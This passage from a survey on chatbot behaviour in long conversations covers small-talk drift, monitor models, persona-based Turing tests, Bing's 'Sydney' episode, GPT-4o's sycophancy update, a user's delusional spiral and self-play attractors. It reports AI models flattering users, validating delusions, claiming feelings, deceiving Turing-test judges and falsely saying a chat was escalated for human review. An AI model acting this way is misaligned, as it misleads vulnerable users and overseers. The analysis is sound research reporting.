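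Ramnauth and colleagues call a fourth problem "emotional loops". When a volunteer mentioned being busy, the model replied with sympathy and a question about what else was adding to the stress. The volunteer felt that the model was "leading the conversation down a rabbit hole" and exaggerating whatever mood they expressed. This did not show up in the tone ratings. Few of the conversations touched on anything negative, and averaging would hide the problem if some chats grew gloomier while others grew more cheerful.

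### A second model that checks the replies

As a remedy, the researchers added an "observer", a second copy of GPT-3.5 that monitored the first. Software measured each draft reply's length, its negative sentiment, how many names and descriptive words it contained, and how well it followed from the previous reply. The software also measured how close the reply's wording was to terms such as "help", "assist" and "information".

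If a draft strayed a little, the observer let it through and sent the speaking model a corrective instruction for its next reply. If it strayed a lot, the observer could make the model rewrite it up to three times. The researchers had the observer require rewrites only occasionally, to keep the conversation moving.

The same three volunteers then held 50 conversations with the new system. Its replies were shorter, less specific, more positive and more coherent than those of ChatGPT-3.5 alone, and closer to the volunteers' own messages in all four respects. This is weak evidence that the chats were better, because the observer enforced the same four qualities that the raters scored, and the researchers had used the first set of conversations to set several of the observer's limits.

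Their tests with a small tabletop robot are more persuasive. Twenty-five people held three spoken conversations with the plain version and three with the version that had the observer. Twenty-one of them complained about the plain version's replies, and one said "it only cared about giving me help like I was a child". Twenty-three praised the other version's replies as relevant, human-like or natural. People who noticed pauses called them awkward in the plain version and thoughtful in the version with the observer.

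The researchers then showed videos of five participants' conversations to 100 people online. On ten-point scales, these viewers rated the version with the observer 1.84 points higher for casualness and 1.53 points higher for human-likeness. A few disagreed, including one who preferred the plain robot because it behaved more like "an inanimate object that does not have feelings".

The observer only gave the speaking model new instructions and left the model itself unchanged, so GPT-3.5 could evidently write better small talk than it did by default. But it needed help to keep this up. Of 250 replies, 106 prompted a corrective instruction and another 14 prompted a forced rewrite.

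### What newer models do

All three models date from 2022 and 2023, and their developers have replaced them several times since. Apparently no one has published a replication with current models. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026), by the same team, relies on the 2024 data. It argues that the models understood casual conversation well enough but drifted because their training favours being useful. It also argues that a prompt written in advance can't prevent this because nothing checks the later replies against it.

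In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested 76 models on 304 messages that need only a short reply. They wrote the shortest adequate answer to each message and counted how many extra characters each model used. If the shortest adequate answer to "thanks" is "You're welcome." (15 characters), a 115-character reply scores 100.

The typical excess differed about tenfold between models, which suggests that wordiness depends heavily on how developers train a model. Only 60 of the messages were in the vague or minimal category, which includes "ok", "cool" and "thanks", and many of those were keyboard mashing or bare pleas such as "help". Each test was a single message and reply, so the tests can't show whether current models still become wordier as a chat goes on.

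Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, studied something close to the emotional loops. They had a language model play users whose disclosures ranged from surface facts to painful feelings. They kept the current disclosure at the same depth and varied what came before it. The assistants' replies differed with this history, especially in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view.

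In one comparison, some simulated users opened up and then returned to surface facts, while others kept to surface facts throughout. Most of the resulting differences were smaller but still detectable four shallow turns later. Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human supporters in a collection of emotional support conversations. On several measures, the models differed from the humans most consistently when the user pulled back. A person who has confided something and wants to return to lighter talk may therefore find an assistant slow to follow. This evidence comes from simulated users and AI judges, and emotional support differs from small talk.

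### Models playing both ends of a phone call

Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, had models write both sides of telephone calls between strangers and compared the results with transcripts of real calls. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two smaller models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, and gave them the topic and the real callers' age, gender and education.

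People averaged 14 words per turn in the main part of a call, while GPT-4 averaged 53 and Claude averaged 84 in one set of conversations. GPT-4 and Claude also imitated their partners too closely. On a measure of how similar successive turns are in meaning, people scored 0.57 early in the conversation and 0.55 later, while GPT-4 went from 0.80 to 0.83. Much of this similarity came from agreeing with the partner, and GPT-4 began 24% of its turns with "absolutely".

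The models also misused the small words people use to manage a conversation. The study counted "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh", while Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people* gives "so", "well", "like" and "anyway" as examples. People said "uh-huh" about once every 100 words, usually as a complete turn to show that they were listening. Most of the models almost never said it. When the researchers told the models to use these words, Claude began 77% of its turns with "oh".

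Human callers took about 12 turns to get to the assigned topic. GPT-4 took four with a basic prompt and eight when the prompt asked for small talk. The extra turns tended to be alike, with "how are you" in nearly every call, compared with fewer than 30% of human openings. People usually said "okay" to signal that they were about to hang up. The models hardly ever did this, but they produced effusive statements about how much they had enjoyed the conversation, and some arranged to meet.

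Even here, the researchers had to discard seven of GPT-4's first 200 conversations because they turned into long lists of advice or broke the required format in other ways.

The researchers then asked people to judge whether transcripts were real. With four-turn snippets, judges called 38% of the models' conversations human and 44% of the real ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' habits were much easier to spot in excerpts of about 400 words, where judges called 29% of the models' conversations human and 64% of the real ones.

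Keeping turns short did not solve the problem. Vicuna and Wayfarer wrote turns nearly as short as people's, perhaps because they produced each call in one go, yet judges called fewer than 20% of their long excerpts human. The Claude set, with its 84-word turns, did better at 48%, though that figure is based on only four excerpts. These results concern imitation of speech, and an assistant replying in a chat window has less need of words like "uh-huh".

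### The same model with and without a persona

Models have done much better at imitating people in writing. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released the results of 1,023 Turing test games with students and paid online participants, published in a journal in 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a model at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Random guessing would pick the model half the time.

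Some models received a prompt to write as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games with this persona prompt and in 36% without it. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1, the figures were 56% and 38%. They picked GPT-4o, which was tested only without the persona, in 21% of games, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

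Interrogators used small talk in 61% of the games, more than any other approach. They asked about people's jobs and what they had done that day. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful for identifying the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that models answer such questions easily because their training text contains so many similar answers.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected a model to do worse in Finnish, but the judges identified it correctly in only 17 of 36 games. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* measured how close people felt to a partner before and after a conversation. Closeness rose by 0.99 points after small talk with an AI that people believed was human and by 1.13 points after small talk with a real person,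 but the margins of error overlap.

### Is the default persona the obstacle?

These results suggest that assistants are poor at small talk mainly because of their default persona, the character they show when nobody has assigned another. A page of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's success without any change to the model. GPT-3.5 also chatted better when an observer kept correcting it.

In the Turing test, however, GPT-4.5 was trying to pass as a person both with and without a persona. The prompt without a persona also told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, but it didn't describe which person to be. The test therefore does not compare a persona with the ordinary assistant. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human-like but may be less able to "figure out what it would take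 to appear human-like".

Giving a model a role does not seem to be enough to prevent long, over-informative turns. Ramnauth and colleagues told their models to be friendly companions, and Mayor and colleagues gave theirs an age, a gender and an education, yet both groups still got such turns. The successful prompt in Jones and Bergen's Turing test also described how the person writes, and they had chosen it as the best of five prompts they tried. Differences between the models and the tasks could account for some of the contrast, but the prompts suggest that specific instructions on how to write matter more than an identity.

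A limited form of the inference therefore holds. By 2025 the best models could write convincing small talk but usually didn't, largely because of their default style. Choosing a suitable style without detailed guidance is also a skill, and they were weaker at it.

Success in the Turing test also depended on deception. The persona let GPT-4.5 make up a job, a past and events from its day, much as Blender had made up having a dog. An assistant that must be honest about what it is can use the short sentences and the humour, but not the invented life story. None of these experiments tested how good small talk can be without an invented life story.

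### What five minutes leaves out

The games in the five-minute test had a median length of eight messages, so a model usually had to write only about four replies. At the rate of drift that Ramnauth and colleagues measured, wordiness would rise by less than a point in a chat that short. The interrogators were also trying to detect a machine, whereas someone who wants company may tolerate more oddities but will probably care more about whether the conversation becomes dull.

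Jones and Bergen later ran a 15-minute version, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa-3.1 in 56%, so a persona can evidently last that long. LLaMa-3.1 had scored 65% with online participants in the shorter test, but the drop is small enough to be chance. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 before the longer test, so its 73% in the shorter one can't be compared directly.

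The two researchers suggest harder tests lasting an hour or more. To show how assistants behave, such a test would also need to include an assistant that wasn't told to pose as a person. The 15-minute version used the persona in every condition, and even the five-minute version did not test an assistant speaking as itself.

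## Bing Chat in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025: long chats that escalated

The longest of those Turing tests limited each conversation to 15 minutes. People at home have talked with chatbots for hours, or returned to the same conversation for weeks. Some of these conversations escalated, with the chatbot's emotion, praise or claims growing stronger from turn to turn.

### Bing Chat and its turn limits

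Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, at first for a limited group of testers. It ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked to it for about two hours and asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of their personality that people hide. The chatbot said its name was Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. It also said that it loved Roose and that he was unhappy in his marriage. When he changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, it gave him advice and then went back to saying it loved him. According to GeekWire, Roose found the conversation so unsettling that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

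Bing could also turn hostile. *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI* quotes a reply in which Bing accused a user of trying to deceive and annoy it, and added, "I have been a good Bing."

Microsoft responded on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*. It wrote that the trouble tended to come in sessions of 15 or more questions, and it offered two explanations. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes took on the tone people used with it, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days*. Microsoft admitted that it had not fully foreseen people using a search chatbot for "social entertainment".

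Both explanations fit the tendency of language models to copy their context, including their own earlier replies. A user who reacts with alarm or fascination adds more emotional text to that context. Roose had also asked the chatbot about a hidden self, and in fiction, machines that are asked about a hidden self usually have one.

On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, and each user to 50 turns a day. It counted a question and its answer as one turn. When a conversation reached the limit, the user had to start again with an empty context. Within days Microsoft raised the limit to six turns and said it intended to go higher. It also let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies. By June the limit was 30 turns.

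A turn limit is quick to introduce because it doesn't change the model, and hard for a chatbot to get around because it removes the text that the model would otherwise keep copying. It doesn't prevent a bad first reply, and a determined user can paste the old conversation into a new one.

A turn limit affects people who want company more than people who want to search. Microsoft said that most users found what they were looking for within five turns, so people who came to search lost little. Conversations for company take longer, and a six-turn limit would have cut off the strangers in Mayor and colleagues' telephone calls at about the point where they got to their assigned topic.

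### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT had no such short limit, and by 2025 many people were using it for personal conversations. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

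OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. Some measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update changed how the model handled user feedback and memory, and added fresher data. It included a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

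With only two signals, the calculation would look like this:

total reward = w₁ × primary signal + w₂ × user feedback

The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each signal counts. OpenAI has not published its weights, but an invented example shows how a small change can matter. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal and 1.5 points lower on user feedback. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the honest reply scores 0.25 higher overall. With equal weights of 0.5, the flattering reply scores 0.25 higher, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. This happens even though neither signal has changed and each could look sensible when tested alone.

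In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up applies to a single reply, so it can't capture how the effect of praise changes with repetition. A user may enjoy being called brilliant once but find it tiresome, or start to believe it, by the tenth time. Casual chat is particularly prone to this problem because it has no right answers to outweigh the user's pleasure.

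OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect of a model trained to please them. Some staff who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and released the model. It later said this was the wrong decision.

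By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had realized something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let personality problems block a launch.

### From a question about pi to saving the world

Allan Brooks, who runs a small business in Canada, began his long conversation with ChatGPT in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. He was therefore talking to a version that OpenAI considered more balanced.

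Brooks's conversation started on a Tuesday afternoon, after his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video of a song about memorising 300 digits of pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms, which it did, and they went on to discuss mathematics and physics. According to Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, who analysed the transcript for the *New York Times*, Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the reporters that the tone changed at this point.

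People making small talk usually let an odd remark go, but ChatGPT treated this one as the beginning of a theory, which soon had a name and then uses. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) lists where it led. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT told Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to report them to the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and it treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. Eventually, according to the chat, the fate of the world was in his hands.

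The conversation lasted about three weeks and 300 hours. ChatGPT wrote more than a million words and Brooks about 90,000, so most of the text influencing each new reply was ChatGPT's own. A tractor beam would have been an absurd answer to the question about pi, but it was a smaller step from a conversation that already contained a revolutionary formula and a threat to the internet.

Hill and Freedman counted more than 50 times that Brooks asked ChatGPT whether any of this was real, and each time it reassured him. Every reassurance then stayed in the conversation as further support for the theory. In Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, explains that chatbots can struggle to recognise when a long conversation has become absurd and to correct course.

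Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks stop believing the theory by telling him that it was almost certainly false. But when Hill and Freedman had versions of Gemini and Claude continue Brooks's conversation from various points in the transcript, both responded much as ChatGPT had, which suggests that Gemini wasn't the more sensible model. When Brooks consulted Gemini, it had only his account of the theory, without hundreds of earlier replies endorsing it.

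### What the classifiers found

Adler checked ChatGPT's side of the conversation with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. OpenAI had developed them with the MIT Media Lab and made them public in March 2025, two months before Brooks's conversation. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

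Agreement is fine when the user is right, and a classifier of this sort doesn't check the mathematics. The sample also comes from a single conversation, which Adler chose because it had gone wrong. The results matter mainly because they show that OpenAI already had a tool that could have raised an alarm. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, quotes Adler's complaint that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

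### The report that ChatGPT did not send

Once Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he questioned this, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

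None of this was true. ChatGPT could not request a human review or detect whether any automatic flag existed. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet he found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added such a feature, which it had not.

The false report looks like another case of the same fault. ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks while he believed in his discovery, and when he became angry about the deception, it agreed with his anger and gave him the response he was demanding. People also usually answer a customer's complaint with an apology and a promise to pass it on, and a language model can write both even if it can't keep the promise.

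Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff. Their first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. After he objected, they sent general advice about chatbots making mistakes. Adler recommends better staffing for such cases. He also suggests that chatbots gently encourage users in long conversations to start new ones, which Bing's turn limit required them to do.

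### OpenAI's measurements of long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many more messages it might give an answer that breaks its rules.

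Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. The accompanying chart covers requests for instructions for suicide or self-harm, but not flattery or grand theories. OpenAI had separately trained the model to avoid affirming delusional beliefs and tested it on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version.

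A test built from a finished conversation has a weakness, because the model writes only the next reply and can't influence what came before. Ahead of the launch of GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the models released that August, gives the share of replies that kept to OpenAI's rules:

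| Subject of the simulated conversation | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 98.7% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The drop in the self-harm score between June and August was statistically significant. OpenAI released the new model anyway, and reported no increase in bad responses in trials with real users. The simulated users are designed to be difficult, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary use.

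These percentages are per reply, so at 90.1%, a conversation with 20 replies would contain about two violations on average. They combine early and late replies, so they don't measure whether a model gets worse as a conversation goes on, the weakness OpenAI had described in 2025.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting levels, so these gains are hard to interpret. The company also introduced short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next. It limited this work to suicide, self-harm and violence, so Brooks's conversation might not have triggered any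 of these safeguards.

### Chat logs from users who reported delusions

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected conversations from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. Many of them came from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o.

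The researchers defined 28 categories of message and used a version of Google's Gemini to label the logs. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority view of human readers 78% of the time. That level of agreement is adequate for identifying broad patterns, but the exact percentages remain uncertain.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of messages. They implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21.2%, and did so at least once in 18 of the 19 logs. OpenAI's early models had been quick to deny having feelings when asked how they were, but a denial at the start evidently offers little protection in a relationship that lasts months.

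Affection often came from both sides. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient. The researchers also estimated how much longer a conversation continued after certain kinds of message:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (category present) + c × (position in the conversation)

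If b were 0.7, the rest of the conversation would be about twice as long when the category was present. The effect for romantic interest was slightly larger. Declarations of love may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may both talk longer and receive more declarations. The regression can't separate these two explanations.

The logs also show that a turn limit might have achieved little. The 4,761 conversations had a median length of only 14 messages, barely more than Bing's early limit allowed. The average was about 82 because a minority were very long. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into a series of new conversations. Another began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

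### Replaying the conversations to newer models

Several of the same researchers then tested whether newer models would respond better. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users, mostly about 20 messages long. The researchers gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply, which a second model scored for harmful behaviour. They then discarded that reply and moved to the user's next message in the original conversation, so every model received the same history.

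One group of behaviours covered endorsing delusions, claiming sentience or impossible abilities, and talking about awakenings. In the original conversations, 86.2% of the chatbots' replies counted as delusional in this sense. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 15.6%. But newer models were not always better. GPT-4o scored about 50% when the researchers ran it again, while the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3%.

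GPT-4o itself dropped from the original level, even though it had written most of those conversations. This may be partly because the researchers had picked out harmful stretches, and a second attempt at an unusually bad reply tends to be less extreme. The test also left out ChatGPT's system prompt and any memories of earlier chats. Moore and colleagues therefore warn that the test may underestimate how often such replies occur in real products.

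The same study has the best evidence on the effect of length. The researchers put more of the earlier messages in front of the same stretch of conversation. With 350 extra messages, failures to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and affectionate ones by about six, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

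So copying its own earlier behaviour may be only part of why a model drifts. In one case, the reasoning produced by Alibaba's Qwen3.5 treated the conversation as a story. It included a statement that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" the user's love made it alive. A user who doesn't know the model is treating the conversation as fiction may believe the reply.

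Each model continued a conversation that another chatbot had already derailed. A newer model might never have reached that point if it had written the replies from the start. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well models recover from a bad history than of how often they create one.

### How often this happens, and whether the chatbot is the cause

The transcripts show what Brooks and ChatGPT wrote, and in what order. They also show that such a conversation can begin with an ordinary school subject. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), a review of 17 cases reported in the press, led by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin at King's College London, found that some followed a similar course, from harmless practical use to a consuming fixation.

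A collection of this kind cannot show how common such cases are, because it includes people only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI can search all its traffic, and in October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, or about 560,000 of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.01% of messages contained such signs.

Small detection errors can badly distort estimates of anything so rare. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10 million messages show such signs, and that a detector finds them all but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless messages. It would flag nearly 11,000 messages, more than nine in ten of them by mistake. OpenAI cautions that small differences in method could change its figures considerably. Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, is concerned that companies are more inclined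 to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

Even an accurate count would include people who would have become ill without a chatbot. People in the early stages of psychosis may well talk to one because it is available at any hour. Brooks had no history of mental illness, which makes it less convincing that he would have become ill anyway but doesn't rule it out. Nolan also describes Alex Taylor, who already had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder when he came to believe that he had found a conscious being inside ChatGPT. Police shot him dead in April 2025 after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

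A chatbot could also worsen an existing illness without having caused it. The replay experiment shows that a long history makes harmful replies more likely, but how those replies affect people remains uncertain. Researchers can't ethically expose vulnerable people to them on purpose, so Moore and colleagues call for careful studies that follow users over time.

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits filed in 2026 allege that ChatGPT caused or contributed to such harm. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on one suit, which alleges that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who died by suicide in 2025. A California man alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions and contributed to a suicide attempt. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

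OpenAI responded to the California suit by saying that its models encourage users to seek real-world help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). When Nolan asked about Brooks, the company said that he had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks during long sessions.

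## Two assistants talking to each other with no task

In self-play, two copies of the same model talk to each other, and each receives the other's replies as if they came from a user. The model therefore writes the whole conversation, whereas ChatGPT wrote most of the words in its long conversation with Allan Brooks. Neither copy has a task, so self-play gives some idea of where a model's habits lead without one.

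### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

In May 2025 Anthropic described such conversations in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing that it published when it released the model. The researchers connected two copies of Claude, gave them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom", and analysed the wording of 200 conversations, each 30 turns long.

The copies greeted each other as fellow AI models and often asked about each other's experiences. In 90–100% of conversations they soon moved on to consciousness and their own existence. Then they thanked and praised each other at length, in increasingly spiritual or poetic language. By the 30th turn most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, and many contained little but Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages that stood for silence.

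Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained Claude to behave this way. An attractor is a pattern of behaviour that conversations settle into from many different starting points. Every prompt in this experiment offered freedom to two AI models, so the starting points were much alike. They were more varied in automated safety tests, where an auditing program gave Claude a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these test conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. One began with plans for darknet servers and hidden payments and ended in Buddhist vocabulary.

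The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 free conversations, an average of 96 times in each. Some other averages are misleading. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725, about nine-tenths of the total, and more than four in five conversations had none.

### Goodbyes that don't end the conversation

In these 30-turn conversations, neither copy could leave. When Anthropic let the copies stop at any point, they stopped after about seven turns. The shorter conversations also covered consciousness and included effusive thanks, but they typically ended before the mysticism, emoji and silence began.

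People usually thank each other at length when a conversation is nearly over. The copies in the longer version may have reached a natural ending and then had to keep replying, so much of the "bliss" could be what Claude writes when it has nothing left to say. This explanation fits the safety tests less well, because the auditor in them was still trying to get something out of Claude.

Newer models have more obvious trouble ending a conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic compared several models in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, again using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the bliss state in 32% of its conversations, and models from the 4.5 generation onwards never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% of its conversations, and Opus 4.6 did so in 57%. With Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in a coherent but circular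 discussion of why the two copies couldn't end the conversation.

In one example, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised not to answer if another symbol came. The other sent a handshake emoji, thanked it and agreed to let that be the last word, but the next message was a turtle emoji. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, a blog post, describes a similar case in which two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to stop but carried on for dozens of exchanges.

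A person can end a chat by not answering, but the software behind an assistant normally has it reply to every message, including a goodbye. In self-play, each farewell therefore produces another. The models in Mayor and colleagues' telephone calls had similar trouble ending conversations.

The topics also changed between generations. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. The change is smaller than it sounds, since Mythos Preview most often talked about uncertainty, including whether it had experiences. Claude Haiku 4.5 talked about the conversation itself in half of its chats. Some copies invented a small task to do together at the start, but dropped it within a few turns. Anthropic observed "a lack of directedness" in all the models when they had no outside objective.

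The newer models no longer drift into mysticism, but they still have little to talk about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists no self-play test in its contents, so this comparison ends with the spring models.

### Do other models have attractors?

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (June 2026), Ko and Geiping looked for similar patterns in models from several companies. They ran 20-turn discussions on 20 controversial social and policy topics. They instructed one participant to support a statement and the other to oppose it, and gave each one reasons for its side. Some discussions paired a model with itself, and others paired two different models.

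Ko and Geiping converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar content have embeddings that are close together. They subtracted each topic's average embedding, which left mainly the differences between models. They then checked whether each model's final replies, or endpoints, clustered together across topics, as they should if the model has an attractor. They call such a cluster a basin.

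Their basin separation score compares a model's distance from its nearest neighbour with its own spread:

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

Here d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between the endpoints of model A and those of model B, the model nearest to A. W(A) is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their centre. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Google's Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping took a score above 1 to mean that a model's basin was separate from its neighbour's.

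The formula can't support that reading, because it gives more than 1 for practically any data. The average squared distance between two sets of points always equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The score is therefore

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + squared distance between the centres) / W(A).

Suppose two models each have endpoints at 1 and 3 on a line. Each model's endpoints have a spread of 1, and the average squared distance between the two sets is 2, so both models score 2 even though their endpoints are identical. Four of the eight models in the study scored below 2.

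The case for separate basins has to rest on other results. When Ko and Geiping plotted the self-play discussions, the models started close together and moved apart, and repeated runs ended in similar places. They also ran a control in which both copies were "discussants" with no side to defend. The models still moved apart, so the supporter and opponent roles can't have caused all of the separation.

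Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both sets of experiments and commented on the conversation itself in both. In Ko and Geiping's study, a language model rated replies for this habit on a scale from 0 to 1, and Haiku averaged 0.33, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Anthropic noticed the same habit when it gave two copies of Haiku no topic, so it is unlikely that either experiment's prompts produced it.

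### Which model changes the other

In the mixed pairs, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved towards its partner. A score of 0 means the model ended where it does in self-play, and 1 means it ended where its partner does in self-play. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and Gemini Flash 0.54. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, at 0.67, but the published pairings include only one partner for it, GPT-4o mini.

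When two different models talked to each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than in self-play. But the models also moved a good deal in directions unrelated to their partner's endpoint, so a mixed discussion is more than a blend of two styles.

Some of the influence was visible in the text. Models that talked with Haiku began to comment more on the conversation. Models also picked up flattery from their partners, most strongly from GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite. A flattering assistant may therefore draw more flattery from its partner, at least if that partner is another model.

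The study is good evidence that models differ in how they behave over 20 turns, but it can't show where a chat about somebody's weekend would go. A debate about a controversial policy gives the models most of what small talk lacks, including a subject and something to say about it. The study also found little escalation of opinion, and in the neutral discussions each model's stated position levelled off.

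### Feedback in numbers

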